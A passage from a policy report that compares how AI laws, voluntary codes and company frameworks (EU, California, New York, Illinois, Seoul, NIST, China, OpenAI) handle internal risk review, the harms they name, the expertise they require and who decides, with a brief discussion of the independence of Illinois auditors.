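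Illinois requires auditors to have experience working with experts on the safety of advanced models, but those experts need not include a biologist. It bans financial interests between auditor and developer, and fees that depend on the result. However, the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again. The outside reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports judge the company's argument about risk more than its compliance with procedure. A developer needs both kinds of review, because it could follow every step and still reach a bad conclusion.

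### The requirements compared

The table shows how each text answers the main questions about internal review, and its status in November 2026.

| Text | Status | Is internal review required? | Harms named | Expertise | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but the legal duties behind it are in force | Yes, before a model goes on the market and after major changes | CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence, manipulation, and other systemic risks the developer finds | Required for testers, not for decision-makers | Left to the developer, which must explain its decision to the AI Office |
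| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes, but the developer designs it | CBRN weapons, unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, loss of control | Not required | Left to the developer |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California | Not required | Left to the developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027; framework and audit duties start in 2028 | Yes, but the developer designs it | Much as in California | Required for auditors, not for reviewers | Left to the developer; auditors assess whether those in charge have authority |
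| Seoul commitments | Voluntary | Companies promise to assess risk before release | None | Not required | Left to the developer |
| NIST general framework | Voluntary | Recommended | No fixed list; covers safety, security, privacy, fairness and other qualities | Varied expertise recommended | Executives |
| NIST misuse guidance | Draft | Recommended | Deliberate misuse, with separate advice on chemical and biological threats and cyberattack | Outside experts encouraged | Left to the developer |
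| China's ethics review rules | General rules in force since 2023; AI rules issued in 2026 | Yes, by a committee, for ethically sensitive work | Broad ethical risks, with a list of projects that need a second review | Technology, ethics and law | The committee, with outside experts for listed projects |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | Company policy since May 2026 | Yes, before release and in some cases for internal use | CBRN, cyber offence, manipulation, loss of control | Outside experts optional | Chief executive or a delegate, under the *Preparedness Framework* |
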